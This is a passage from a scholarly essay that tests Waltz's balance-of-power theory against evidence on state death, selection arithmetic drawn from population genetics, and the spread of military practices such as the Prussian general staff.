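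India also offers some of the best evidence that failing to balance can be fatal. In the war of 1790–1792, Hyderabad and the Marathas, a confederacy that dominated much of central India, joined the East India Company against the southern state of Mysore. The Company ended Mysore's independence in 1799 and broke the Marathas in 1818. Hyderabad, Mysore and the Marathas each had more to fear in the long run from the Company than from one another, but they never combined against it for long enough to stop it. Waltz could fairly say that they suffered for not helping themselves effectively. But the result was one power in charge of the subcontinent rather than a population of successful balancers.

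Elsewhere, balancing would probably not have helped. The chiefs who ceded Fiji to Britain in 1874 had no realistic way to gather enough allies or arms to resist a determined European navy. When the gap in strength is that wide, weak states are eliminated whatever policy they choose, so their elimination is not evidence of which policy is better. Many of the colonized states also regained their statehood. The Asian Review of Books notes that Butcher and Griffiths classify Fiji, Korea and Cambodia among the states that died and were later "resurrected".

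### Was the killing done before 1815?

A defender of the elimination argument might reply that most elimination happened long ago. The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote in 1975 that Europe had some five hundred more or less independent political units in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. On this view, Waltz's death rate is low because harsh competition had already eliminated the careless states.

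Tilly's figures imply an average net loss of about 0.75 per cent a year over four centuries, which is again slow by the standards of business, though it removed nineteen out of every twenty units. Rendall collects several objections to the idea that this past selection explains how states behave today. Leading neorealists (scholars in Waltz's tradition) do not seem to believe that selection was completed in the past. If it was, nothing now removes a state that later becomes careless, for example after a revolution or a change of dynasty. The explanation also requires the traits that kept a state alive in 1600 to be much the same as those that keep one alive now. One can add that most of today's states lie outside Europe and never took part in its early modern competition.

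How European states disappeared is a further difficulty. Many dynastic states passed to another ruler by marriage or inheritance. Brittany joined France after its duchess married two French kings, and Scotland ceased to be a separate state in 1707, after its own parliament voted for union with England. The largest single elimination of German states came in 1803, when the Holy Roman Empire approved a settlement that abolished more than a hundred small territories, mostly church lands and free cities. It did so to compensate princes who had lost land to France west of the Rhine. The bishops and city councils lost their states because they were weak and their land was convenient to hand over, not because they had misjudged the balance of power in a way their neighbours had avoided.

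Some of the princes who gained in 1803 later gained more by joining the stronger side. Bavaria and Württemberg fought as Napoleon's allies, and their rulers became kings in 1806. They deserted him in 1813, once he was losing, and kept much of what they had acquired, so if the episode selected for anything, it was for switching sides at the right time.

In *The Incredible Shrinking State* (2004), David Lake and Angela O'Mahony found that the average state grew during the nineteenth century and shrank during the twentieth. If small or weak states were being steadily eliminated, the average size should not have started to fall. Decolonization instead created many such states.

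### Did the dead states fail to balance?

Fazal's finding that buffer states are especially likely to die is the most important evidence on why states die. She argues that the rivals on either side would each leave the buffer alone if they could be sure the other would too. But neither can credibly promise to do so, and whoever takes the territory gains strength and a better position, so each has a reason to move first. This explanation is realist in that the rivals act out of fear under anarchy, but the buffer state dies because of its location rather than because it failed to balance.

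States cannot adopt another state's location as they can its policy. If conquest removes states because they lie between Germany and Russia, the survivors will be those that lie elsewhere, and their foreign policies may be of any kind. Setear makes this point about the Second World War when he asks, in a passage Rendall quotes, whether Switzerland and Sweden really conducted their foreign policies with so much more skill than Belgium and Norway. All four were neutral when the war began. Germany invaded Belgium on its way to France, and Norway for its coast and the route by which Swedish iron ore reached German ports. It could buy the ore without occupying Sweden.

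Poland and Hanover were both eliminated even though they tried to balance. Poland had an alliance with France from 1921, a British guarantee from March 1939, and a large army, but Germany and the Soviet Union divided it between them in September 1939. In 1866 the kingdom of Hanover sided with Austria against Prussia, the rising power in Germany. Its army won a battle at Langensalza on 27 June but surrendered two days later, and Prussia annexed the whole country. If every losing effort counted as a failure to balance, the theory could not be proved wrong.

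Some cases support Waltz. In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded military bases from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and all three agreed. By August 1940 it had annexed them. Finland refused comparable demands and fought through the winter. It lost about a tenth of its territory but kept its independence. Resistance probably helped, though Finland also had more space, worse roads for an invader and more time to prepare. If most state deaths looked like the Baltic ones, states could plausibly learn self-help from seeing others eliminated.

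Fazal's result on power makes that doubtful. If internal balancing protected states well, strong states should outlive weak ones by a clear margin, but they do not seem to. Rendall remarks that countries as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea all survive.

This evidence damages Waltz's theory less than it first appears to, because states arm and seek allies when they are threatened, while a state on a remote island can neglect its army for a century. People who take heart medicine die of heart disease more often than people who don't, but that doesn't mean the medicine is harmful. A simple comparison of balancers with non-balancers would be misleading in the same way. Fazal's controls partly solve this problem, but a proper test would need to measure how much danger each state faced and whether it responded as well as it could. Power and alliances are only rough substitutes for those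 measures. Her results do rule out the simple view that a state's strength reliably determines whether it survives.

A state can also be eliminated because other states failed to balance. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the borderlands of Czechoslovakia, which had a strong army and an alliance with France. Six months later Germany occupied Prague and Czechoslovakia ceased to exist, though the main failure to balance was British and French. France suffered the consequences in 1940, when Germany defeated it, but Britain never lost control of its foreign policy. Selection works only if the states that choose a policy bear its consequences. External balancing depends on what several governments do together, so the consequences often fall on other states.

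### Recognition and the end of conquest

Recognition by other states is a serious alternative to balancing as an explanation of which states survive. In *Anomaly and Commonplace in European Political Expansion*, David Strang (1991) compared polities that the Western powers recognized as sovereign with those they did not. Recognized polities were much less likely than unrecognized ones to become colonies, and much less likely than dependencies to merge or dissolve. Strang argued that balance-of-power politics does not easily account for these differences. He thought it more plausible that states belong to a community whose members acknowledge each other's right to exist, and that they regarded outsiders as open to conquest.

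Recognition and strength are hard to separate, however. Ethiopia won wide acceptance as an independent state partly because it had shown it was difficult to conquer, destroying an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Recognition did not save the country when Italy came back forty years later with aircraft and poison gas. Siam, by contrast, survived as a buffer between British Burma and French Indochina, largely because Britain and France agreed in 1896 to leave its central region alone. Fazal allows for such exceptions, in which something limits the neighbours' resources or incentives for conquest.

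Since 1945, conquest has nearly stopped eliminating states. Fazal attributes this to a norm against conquest backed by the United States. Nuclear weapons and the difficulty of governing hostile populations could also explain it, and comparing the periods before and after 1945 can't easily separate the three explanations because they all emerged at about the same time. For Waltz's argument, the timing matters more than the cause, because the United States and the Soviet Union balanced against each other for four decades during this period. Elimination of states at the time cannot explain why they kept balancing, although memories of earlier eliminations may.

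Douglas Lemke's *How States Die* widens the idea of state death further by counting as a state any state-like body that controls a populated territory, whether or not others recognize it. Lemke calls the unrecognized ones "territorial contenders". He counts Somalia as dying in 1991, when its government collapsed. On Fazal's definition it did not, since no other state took over its foreign policy. A review from PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reports that defeat raised the risk of death for contenders too, which fits Waltz's picture of a dangerous world. It adds that death rates after 1945 seem to have fallen more for contenders than for recognized states. That is odd if the new norm protects recognized sovereigns in particular, though death rates for recognized states may have had less room to fall. The review concludes that the findings as a whole are closer to the idea of an international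 society with rules than to realism.

The norm could also weaken. Fazal warned in her 2007 book that violent state death might become common again if American power or preferences changed. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, she wrote in the subtitle of an essay that year, *The Return of Conquest?*, that the future of global order "hinges on Ukraine". If the Russian forces advancing on Kyiv had installed a government that took its foreign policy from Moscow, Ukraine would have counted as a state death. They failed, and in September Russia instead declared four Ukrainian provinces part of its own territory. Counts of state deaths exclude seizures of part of a country, however large. The death rate can therefore stay near zero while conquest returns, and governments may well become more frightened long before the rate rises.

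### What Waltz's reply concedes

Waltz responds to the low death rate by saying that great powers, the states his theory is mainly about, seldom die but their fortunes "nevertheless rise and fall". But if great powers hardly ever disappear, elimination does little to make them balance, and they must do so mainly because of differences in growth, imitation or fear. Rendall observes that Waltz's reply also changes the meaning of success from surviving to reaching the top and staying there.

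A state can have one of these kinds of success without the other. Rendall points to Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands, which all dropped out of the competition among great powers and survived, while some stronger states collapsed. A government that cares mainly about its country's survival might conclude from Portugal's example that it need not compete. Waltz assumed only that states want to survive, and that wish alone does not give a state a reason to fear dropping out as Portugal did.

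The great powers that did lose control of their foreign policy had seldom neglected the balance of power. Germany and Japan lost control of theirs to the victors in 1945, after each had tried to conquer its region, and regained it within about ten years. Their defeat is good evidence that bids for domination can end in disaster, and it helps to explain why such bids fail, but it does not show that states suffer for leaving the balancing to others.

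Like elimination, loss of great-power rank does not fall reliably on states that fail to balance. The Dutch Republic did as much as any state to organize the coalitions that held back Louis XIV of France between 1672 and 1713. It ended those wars on the winning side but so deep in debt that it never again acted as a great power. Prussia became a great power a generation later, after Frederick the Great seized the rich province of Silesia from Austria in 1740 and kept it.

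## How many generations and losses would elimination need?

Even if, despite all the exceptions, elimination fell mainly on states that failed to balance, balancing would take time to become common, and many states would have to die in the process. A short calculation that biologists use to follow the spread of genes gives a rough estimate of how long this would take and how many states would die.

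### What elimination requires

As with the shoe shops, some states must already have the right policy, they must keep it, and it must make a real difference to their survival. Removing the careless states then raises the proportion with the right policy, but it also leaves fewer states. To keep the number up, new states must appear, and they must resemble the survivors or the gain is lost. Animals do this by reproducing. Rendall points out that fitness in biology depends on reproduction as well as survival, and that Alchian and Waltz concentrated on survival.

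States rarely produce new states that share their power or policies. Great powers have founded many colonies, but Rendall regards the United States, which grew out of British colonies, as the only indisputable case of one becoming a great power. Most states that appeared after 1945 came out of collapsing empires and did not inherit their former rulers' foreign policies. For example, Britain helped found NATO in 1949, while India, which had left the British Empire two years earlier, stayed out of both Cold War blocs.

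### The speed

Suppose the number of states is fixed and a share p of them balance. States that balance die at a rate of m a year, and the others die at a higher rate, m + s. The selection difference, s, is the extra death rate among states that don't balance.

Each year the balancers lose a fraction mp of all the places in the system. Deaths of both kinds together open up a fraction m + s(1 − p). If new states copy the types already present in proportion to their numbers, balancers fill a share p of these vacancies. Subtracting their losses from their gains leaves

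dp/dt = s p(1 − p)

The ordinary death rate m cancels out, so selection is no faster in a violent system than in a peaceful one unless the violence falls more heavily on one type of state. The share of balancers grows fastest when they make up half the system. It grows more slowly when they are rare, because newcomers have few of them to copy, and also when they are common, because few careless states remain to be removed.

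Under this equation, the odds p/(1 − p) grow exponentially at the rate s. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10 per cent and 9 to 1 at 90 per cent, an 81-fold increase. Rising from 10 to 90 per cent therefore takes (ln 81)/s years, or about 4.4/s.

If s is 0.002, meaning two extra deaths a year for every thousand careless states, the share of states that balance takes about 2,200 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. This value of s implies extra deaths averaging 0.1 per cent of all states a year, which is about the rate of permanent conquest since 1815, so it is not unreasonably low. If s is 0.1, the same change takes 44 years. Such a large difference in death rates is possible among firms, since more than one in ten close every year.

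The calculation so far assumes that states never change their policies. If governments of both kinds instead switch at random, on average once in fifty years, the equation gains a term u(1 − 2p), with u at 0.02. When s is 0.002, the share of balancers then settles at about 51 per cent instead of eventually reaching 90. Random switching alone would produce 50 per cent. When s is 0.1, the share settles at about 84 per cent. Slow selection can therefore make balancers predominate only if states keep their policies through revolutions and changes of dynasty, and few foreign policies have lasted that long.

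### The toll

The same equation gives the number of deaths. Extra deaths occur at a rate of s(1 − p) per place in the system, while the share of balancers, p, rises at a rate of s p(1 − p). Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1/p extra deaths per place for each unit of increase in p, which does not depend on s. Integrating from p = 0.1 to p = 0.9 gives ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 extra deaths per place. A system of 150 states would need about 330 extra deaths, whether they were spread over forty years or two thousand.

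Elimination takes more than one death per place because most of the states that die early are replaced by others that also fail to balance and must die too. When only a tenth of states balance, this happens with nine out of ten vacancies. The 330 deaths do not include any that would have happened anyway.

The toll is lower if vacancies are filled differently or not at all. If a balancer fills every vacancy, each death of a careless state permanently raises the balancers' share, and the toll falls to 0.8 per place. The victors of 1945 did something similar when they occupied western Germany and Japan, which both became American allies within ten years. If vacancies stay empty, the toll is about 0.9 per place, but a system that began with 150 states ends with about 17.

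| How vacancies are filled | Deaths per place | Deaths among 150 states | Years if s = 0.002 | Years if s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the types present | 2.2 | 330 | 2,200 | 44 |
| Always by a balancer | 0.8 | 120 | 1,100 | 22 |
| Not at all | 0.9 | 133 | 2,200 | 44 |

These numbers give only a rough sense of scale, since no real system has a fixed number of places and balancing is a matter of degree. Fifty conquests in two centuries, among an average of about eighty states, come to roughly 0.6 per place. Even if every conquered state had been careless, that would be less than a third of the 2.2.

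J. B. S. Haldane, a British geneticist, found the same result in *The Cost of Natural Selection* (1957), reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990). When selection is fairly weak, the number of deaths needed to replace one gene with another depends mainly on how rare the favoured gene is at the start, and hardly at all on the strength of selection. For organisms that simply copy themselves, the closest comparison to the imaginary states above, replacement takes about 4.6 deaths per member of the population if the favoured type starts at one in a hundred, and 9.2 if it starts at one in ten thousand. For animals that reproduce sexually, he took 30 as a typical figure. Very strong selection requires fewer deaths. If every member of the losing type dies in the first generation, none can refill the vacancies, so there is at most one death per place.

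Haldane wanted to know how much selection a species can withstand, and he used the peppered moth as his example. Soot had blackened tree trunks in industrial parts of England, so birds could easily spot the pale moths resting on them, and a dark form spread. Birds could halve the share of conspicuous moths in a single day. Haldane calculated that if ten other independently inherited characters had been under equally severe selection at the same time, only one in 1,024 of the original type would have survived. The species would presumably have died out, but it could have survived ten such episodes in different centuries.

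States face the same difficulty, because besides balancing they need sound finances, competent officers and a settled way of passing power from one ruler to the next. If each of these had to spread separately by elimination, each would require its own few hundred deaths. Haldane added that replacing a gene with one that has barely noticeable effects takes as many deaths as replacing it with one that has large effects. A small improvement in diplomacy would therefore require as many deaths as a large one, and it would take far longer to spread because s would be smaller.

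Later biologists, including John Maynard Smith, objected that one death can remove several bad traits at once. Elimination among states would likewise need fewer losses if the careless states were usually also bankrupt and badly led. The Dutch Republic, however, balanced energetically and ruined its finances by doing so.

### Clans in New Guinea

Few states have died in modern times, but some smaller societies disappear often enough for researchers to count the disappearances. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson collected the evidence from New Guinea in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995). They wanted to know whether customs that benefit a whole group could have spread because groups without them died out.

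The Mae Enga of the highlands, whom the anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt had studied, were the best documented of the New Guinea peoples that Soltis, Boyd and Richerson covered. Peter Turchin writes in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that Meggitt estimated that 35 per cent of Mae Enga men died of causes connected with war. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson calculated from Meggitt's data that 18 per cent of the clans disappeared in a 25-year generation. Across the peoples they covered, the rate ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent a generation, with a median of 16.7.

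At the median rate, 2.2 losses per place would take about 13 generations, or 330 years, if every loss fell on a clan without the useful custom. A custom that began in one clan out of a hundred would need about 27 generations, or 670 years. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, who treated the extinction rate as an upper limit on the speed of the process, similarly estimated that a single trait would need roughly 500 to 1,000 years to spread. Their estimate comes from places where a group's yearly risk of disappearing was several times higher than the risk modern states have faced.

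The real process was probably even slower. A clan usually died when it lost a war and its members scattered to live with relatives in other clans. The people survived and could take their customs with them, which would reduce the differences between clans that selection depends on. The inhabitants of a conquered state usually survive as well.

Turchin adds that the wars mostly took place between clans that shared a language and a way of life. Whole language groups hardly ever died out, which is why New Guinea still has more than a thousand languages. The frequent elimination of clans could therefore spread a custom that only some neighbouring clans had, but could hardly change anything they all shared. Similarly, if every state in a region conducts diplomacy the same way, wars among them will not select for a better way, however many states die.

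### Few competitors and changing conditions

The equation describes average growth, which is a reliable guide only in large populations, and there have usually been only five to eight great powers. By the arithmetic above, a system of six would need about 13 deaths for balancing to spread from a tenth of its members to nine-tenths, although a tenth of six is less than one power.

Suppose that whenever one of six great powers drops out, a newcomer takes its place and adopts the policy of one of the others at random. Let r be the death rate of careless powers divided by that of balancers. Whenever the number of balancers changes, the odds are r to 1 that it rises. The balancers are then like a gambler who bets one coin at a time, at those odds, until he has either all the coins or none. If they begin with i places out of N, their chance of taking over the whole system is

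(1 − 1/rⁱ) / (1 − 1/rᴺ)

If careless powers die 20 per cent more often than balancers, and three of the six powers balance at the start, the balancers take over in 63 per cent of cases. In the other 37 per cent, the careless powers take over by luck. If careless powers die twice as often, they still take over about one time in nine. In a system of 150 states where half balance at the start, a 20 per cent difference in death rates leaves less than a one in 500,000 chance that the balancers fail to take over.

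Haldane described the same problem in a 1956 paper on plant breeding. He imagined a breeder who keeps 25 lines of a plant, with selection just strong enough to preserve a certain kind of variation in 8 per cent of them. On average two lines should have the variation, but in any one generation there is a 12 per cent chance that none will, and then it is gone for good. With only eight lines, the chance would be about 51 per cent. Unlike the plant variation, balancing can return after every state has abandoned it, because a government can choose to take it up again. But selection would not explain that return, since the government would be acting for its own reasons.

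Luck also makes past survival hard to interpret. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians form pairs and toss a coin every second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years about a hundred pairs will still be playing, and if the players leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so will be playing after a thousand years. The long-lived pairs have no special skill. Alchian concluded that a firm's survival for a century proves nothing unless we know how many firms started out with it. Likewise, a state that has survived since 1500 may have a wise foreign policy, or it may be one of the few lucky ones among the many that existed then.

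Selection also works only if the same policy remains the right one. In Alchian's story of the travellers leaving Chicago, if somebody moved the petrol to a different road, some of the stranded travellers could drive on, and those who had been doing well would run out. He expected new conditions to produce a new set of dominant firms only if those conditions lasted "very long". The land walls of Constantinople served the city well for a thousand years, until Ottoman guns breached them in 1453. At a selection difference of 0.002, a policy needs more than two thousand years to go from 10 to 90 per cent.

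### Objections from the theory of the firm

Economists had already found faults of this kind in the argument about firms. Sidney Winter examined Milton Friedman's version in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994) describes Winter as trying to identify the circumstances in which selection could favour profit-maximising firms. Winter built simple models of an industry in which some firms prospered and others declined. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he recalled that Friedman's conclusion depended on several key assumptions that Friedman had not mentioned.

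Friedman had also treated habit and chance as interchangeable, but of the two, only habit can carry a good policy forward. A firm that decides by chance will probably decide differently next year, so the profit from this year's lucky decision will pay for expanding some other policy.

Later models of competing firms give further reasons for doubt, several of which *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) reviews. Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison found that competition can take a very long time to settle into its final pattern, and that a weaker type of firm often survives if it gets an early foothold. Jerker Denrell and two colleagues showed that selection can even work against the most skilful firms. This happens when luck tends to persist from year to year and occasionally produces extreme results, so the top performers are mostly the luckiest. William Barnett argued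 that large organisations have advantages that protect them from failure even when they compete badly. Russia's size similarly allowed it to survive mistakes in 1812 and 1941 that would have destroyed a smaller country.

Edith Penrose pointed out in 1952 that nothing guarantees a surplus of firms, and without newcomers waiting to take its place, a bad firm can linger. Her more basic objection, as Levallois explains in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, was that the comparison with biology left out the most important cause of what firms do, the goals and plans of the people who run them. An analogy can explain events only if there is some reason to think that the two cases work in the same way, and she saw none here.

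Penrose also worried that describing the growth of firms as a law of nature gives it an "aura of 'naturalness'" and draws attention away from human decisions and public policy. Her example was John D. Rockefeller, who had compared the growth of a large business to the breeding of a perfect rose, which requires sacrificing the early buds around it. A similar danger exists in foreign policy, since a government that believes balances form by themselves has less reason to help form one. Levallois reports that Penrose became much friendlier to evolutionary thinking in economics later in life.

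The argument about intention counts against elimination as an explanation, but not against balancing. Finland and Sweden stayed out of military alliances throughout the Cold War, but both applied to join NATO in May 2022, less than three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, even though no state had been eliminated. Alchian's travellers could not have done this because, by assumption, they could not see that other cars were running out of petrol.

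### Growth and imitation

Differences in growth could shorten the time without eliminating any states. Let p now be the balancers' share of the system's total power instead of their share of its states. If balancers' power grows faster than other states' by g a year, their share follows the same equation, with g in place of s. An advantage of one percentage point a year takes it from 10 to 90 per cent in about 440 years, and two points take about 220. Even 220 years is slow compared with the rise and fall of great powers, but it is ten times faster than selection by conquest at s = 0.002. The other states could also grow faster than the balancers, since armies are expensive and a state that leaves the arming to its neighbours can invest the money instead.

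Imitation can be faster still. Suppose that each careless government studies one other state, picked at random, about once every ten years, and starts balancing if that state is doing so. The same equation applies with a rate of 0.1, and balancing spreads from 10 to 90 per cent in 44 years. Elimination would be as fast if a tenth of all careless states died every year.

That result depends on careless states copying balancers but not the reverse. If balancers are just as ready to copy careless states, each group's share changes only by chance. So imitation favours balancing only to the extent that governments can tell that balancing kept another state safe.

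## Do states copy what works, and how fast?

Waltz's theory could hold even though states rarely die, because practices can also spread by imitation. No great power disappeared between 1871 and 1914, yet the great powers' armies became much more alike. If governments copied successful ways of balancing as readily as they copied Prussian ways of running an army, the rarity of conquest would matter little to the theory. But they would have to copy fairly quickly and choose the right practices to copy.

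### Natural and cultural selection

Alexander Wendt is a leading constructivist, meaning he thinks shared ideas largely determine what states want. In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), he distinguishes natural selection from cultural selection, which roughly match Waltz's competition and socialization. Natural selection works through elimination. In cultural selection, states acquire traits from one another through imitation or learning, which requires thought. Imitation can change a whole population within a single generation, once an idea has visibly succeeded.

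Wendt accepts that natural selection may have made early states selfish and warlike. He cites Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, against about 200 today. That decline averages less than 0.3 per cent a year. Wendt thinks natural selection has only a marginal effect on modern states, which survive easily.

Governments imitate those they regard as successful, but success can mean either wealth and power or prestige, and ideas about both change. Conquering a neighbour once brought a king glory, but today it tends to make a government a pariah. Governments will therefore copy whatever people admire at the time, whether or not it helps a state survive.

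Wendt's other form of cultural selection is social learning. He imagines two states that meet for the first time and share no ideas about each other. One acts, the other interprets the act and responds, and each gradually learns what the other takes it to be. A state that others treat as an enemy is likely to become one. Waltz's quarrelling couple were in much the same position, but Wendt adds that a long quarrel can change what the two sides want as well as what they do. He calls Waltz's own account of competition and socialization "not well developed", and points out that Waltz assumes states are self-regarding before they meet, so neither process can explain how they became self-regarding.

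### The Prussian general staff

The Prussian general staff, Waltz's own example, is the best case for imitation. In peacetime its officers studied past campaigns and prepared mobilisation plans, which later included railway timetables. They also rotated through the field armies, so commanders far apart had advisers trained to approach a problem in the same way.

Prussia had itself learned from a defeat. Modern War Institute's *From Prussia with Love* traces the reforms to October 1806, when Napoleon crushed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt. The reformers borrowed a good deal from the French, and by 1813 Prussia was again fighting Napoleon. Few other armies took much interest in the Prussian staff over the next half century, because Prussia fought no major war between 1815 and 1864. Their interest grew when Prussia beat Austria at Königgrätz on 3 July 1866 and captured the French emperor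 at Sedan on 2 September 1870.

The table shows roughly when the other powers acquired a central staff with a substantial role of its own. Staffs gained authority in stages, so other dates are defensible, especially for France, which set up a weaker version in 1874.

| State | Central staff | Years after 1870 | Recent experience of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary | 1875 | 5 | Lost to Prussia in 1866 |
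| Japan | 1878 | 8 | Samurai rebellion in 1877 |
| Italy | 1882 | 12 | Lost to Austria at Custoza in 1866 |
| France | 1890 | 20 | Lost to Germany in 1870–1871 |
| United States | 1903 | 33 | Badly organised campaign in Cuba in 1898 |
| Russia | 1905 | 35 | Losing to Japan in 1904–1905 |
| Britain | 1906 | 36 | Early defeats in South Africa in 1899 |

Waltz's claim that states copied the staff system quickly is fair for Austria-Hungary and Japan, but Russia took thirty-five years and France took twenty, partly because French republican politicians distrusted a powerful permanent chief of staff. Waltz's two exceptions, Britain and the United States, did adopt the system, but late. They may well have waited because they were far from the main competition, but they finally acted because they had performed poorly against much weaker opponents, not because a neighbour with a better staff threatened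 them.

Counting Germany, the number of great powers with the staff rose from one to all eight in 36 years, about as fast as a copying rate of 0.1 a year would produce. Conscription, the duty of young men to serve in the military, spread faster. Austria-Hungary introduced general conscription in 1868, France in 1872, Japan in 1873 and Russia in 1874.

The political scientist Barry Posen argued in 1993 that imitation of the mass army helped spread nationalism. A mass army replaces its losses by calling up more civilians. After France raised one in the 1790s, its enemies struggled to keep up because their professional forces were small. But civilians fight well only if they can follow written instructions and will keep going when no officer is watching them. Posen argues that governments therefore promoted schooling and national feeling largely for military reasons. This suggests why some copying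 is slow, since a government can buy rifles within a year or two but has to wait for schoolchildren to grow up.

Armies can also become alike without copying each other. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* uses data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and finds that railways greatly increased the size of armies by making it possible to supply more men. It finds little evidence that the French Revolution was a turning point in how many men states mobilised. If this is right, the great powers may have ended up with huge armies because they all built railways, and they may have needed army staffs to run the trains. But railways can't explain why Japan, which had French instructors in the 1870s and could have kept them, brought in a Prussian major, Jakob Meckel, to teach at its staff college in 1885.

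### Chile, Argentina and Brazil

South America offers a cleaner test, because its states were far from Prussia and had no quarrel with it. *Military Emulation in Chile, 1885–1914* (Resende-Santos, 2007) describes Chile as the first state in the region to import the Prussian system wholesale, including its weapons, conscription, officer training and general staff. Chile hired a German captain, Emil Körner, in 1885, opened a war academy the next year and introduced conscription in 1900.

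Chile did this to prepare for future danger, after beating Bolivia and Peru in the War of the Pacific (1879–1884) and taking valuable territory from both. Victory had made Chile anxious, the historian Andrew Kirkendall explains in a review of Resende-Santos's book excerpted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009). The fighting had exposed how much its army needed reform, the conquests had made its neighbours more hostile, and a war with Argentina seemed imminent.

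Argentina followed once it could afford to. Many Argentines distrusted Germany because of its close ties with Chile, but their government hired German instructors and introduced conscription in 1901. By 1914 Argentina's wealth had helped make it the main military power on the continent. Brazil was slowest, because civilians distrusted the military and the state governments were strong enough to obstruct compulsory service, even though its first two presidents after the monarchy fell in 1889 were soldiers who knew how weak the army was. Brazil passed a conscription law in 1908 and held its first draft lottery in 1916, thirty-one years after Körner reached Chile.

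This sequence fits Waltz well. Each government reacted to its neighbours, and Chile's reform set a standard that the others had to meet, as Resende-Santos puts it. Chile and Argentina came close to war around 1900, then agreed in May 1902 to limit their navies. The earlier distribution of power did not return, however, because Argentina was richer and came out ahead once both countries used the same methods. Copying removes an advantage that comes from better organisation, but it preserves or even enlarges one that comes from money and population.

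How much Chile copied is disputed. *The Grand Illusion* (Sater and Herwig 1999) draws on Chilean and European archives to argue that the army adopted only the most superficial aspects of the German model. It looked Prussian from outside but was ill-fed, poorly equipped and corrupt. If that is right, Chile is weaker evidence that states copy what works, but not necessarily weaker evidence that copying leads to balancing. Such an army could still alarm Argentina into arming if Argentine ministers didn't know how weak it was, and they could see the German instructors and new German guns much more easily than the rations.

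### Why some states cannot copy

Jeffrey Taliaferro, a political scientist who combines Waltz's theory with domestic politics, tried in 2006 to explain why threatened states do not always copy the leaders. He argued that a threat gives a government a reason to copy, but that the government must also be able to draw money and men from its society. That ability depends on the state's institutions and on whether nationalism or some other ideology makes people willing to contribute. A threatened state will tend to copy if it has this ability, but otherwise it probably can't, at least for some time. A secure state that has the ability is free to experiment with its own methods.

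China copied modern military equipment, while Japan also built a government that could pay for it and direct it. In 1871 Japan's new government abolished the feudal domains, which had kept their own armies and taxes. Two years later it introduced conscription and a land tax payable in money. Qing China had had more warning, having lost wars to Britain in 1842 and to Britain and France in 1860. It bought modern weapons, including two German-built battleships more powerful than any ship in the Japanese navy. But provincial officials raised and paid for much of China's armed forces, and when war with Japan came in 1894, the northern fleet fought with very little help from China's other fleets. Japan won within nine months.

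Michael Horowitz argued in 2010 that how fast a military innovation spreads depends as much on the innovation as on the state adopting it. Some innovations cost a great deal per unit, some require an organisation to change its habits and career paths, and those that do both spread slowly. Aircraft carriers are expensive, and they also require a navy to promote pilots and practise a dangerous kind of flying for years. Navies around the world saw carriers decide the Pacific war of 1941–1945, but only a handful have ever operated large ones. The Soviet Union balanced against American carriers without imitating them, relying mainly on submarines and long-range missiles. A state that can field neither carriers nor a counter to them may look for an ally that can, so states may form more alliances when copying is too hard.

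Even a large state with a clear model may need several attempts. According to Dall'Agnol (2022), in *From Offsetting to Emulation*, Russia tried to reform its military in 1992, 1997 and 2003 without fundamentally changing it, and succeeded only with the reform that began in 2008. That was seventeen years after the United States demonstrated its new way of fighting in the 1991 war against Iraq. *Cultural foundations of military diffusion* (2006) similarly describes countries learning of innovations through demonstrations in war and professional contacts across borders, but differing in what they adopt.

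### Learning from very few wars

Jason Sharman, who compared the death rates of states and firms, doubts that governments can learn from each other well enough to replace elimination. He sets out five conditions for learning. Feedback must be frequent, and circumstances must change slowly enough for old lessons to remain true. Governments must be able to tell which policy caused which result, and they need an incentive to improve and the ability to reform.

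Europe's great powers met few of these conditions after 1871. They did not fight each other in Europe for 43 years, so an officer who was 25 at Sedan was 69 when the next war between them began. By then armies had machine guns and quick-firing artillery, and much of what officers had learned at Sedan was out of date.

Sharman concludes that learning is credible only where elimination is already strong. Firms whose competitors fail every week have many failures to study and a good reason to study them. States rarely die, so on this view they have neither, and imitation can't make up for weak elimination in Waltz's theory.

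The argument leaves out defeat, which is far more common than state death and can be nearly as frightening. France survived the war of 1870–1871, but it lost Alsace and part of Lorraine and paid Germany five billion francs. It passed a new conscription law within eighteen months of the peace. Governments can also learn from another state's defeat. Japanese officials studied China's 1842 loss to Britain with alarm, more than a decade before American warships forced Japan to open its ports.

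Foresight prompts reform less reliably than defeat does. After Königgrätz, the French military attaché in Berlin, Baron Stoffel, sent home detailed warnings about the Prussian army, and Napoleon III wanted a much larger force to meet it. The legislature disliked the cost and the extra service. A law of 1868 created a new reserve but limited its training to about two weeks a year, and the reserve was barely organised when war came. France had the information and the incentive to reform two years before its defeat, but would not pay for reform until it had lost.

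It is also hard to tell from a few vivid defeats what caused them. Many observers credited Prussia's victory in 1866 to its breech-loading rifle, which soldiers could reload lying down. France adopted a breech-loader with about twice the range that same year, but still lost to Prussia in 1870. Observers would soon notice such a mistake if they had hundreds of wars to compare, but one or two wars can support almost any explanation.

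Armies also choose which wars to study. Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Military Legacy of the Civil War* observes that the American war of 1861–1865 made little impression on European soldiers, who had five wars of their own to study between 1853 and 1871. European officers preferred quick, recent victories close to home, although the long siege of Petersburg, Virginia, with its miles of trenches, resembled the Western Front of 1915 more closely than the 1870 Battle of Sedan did.

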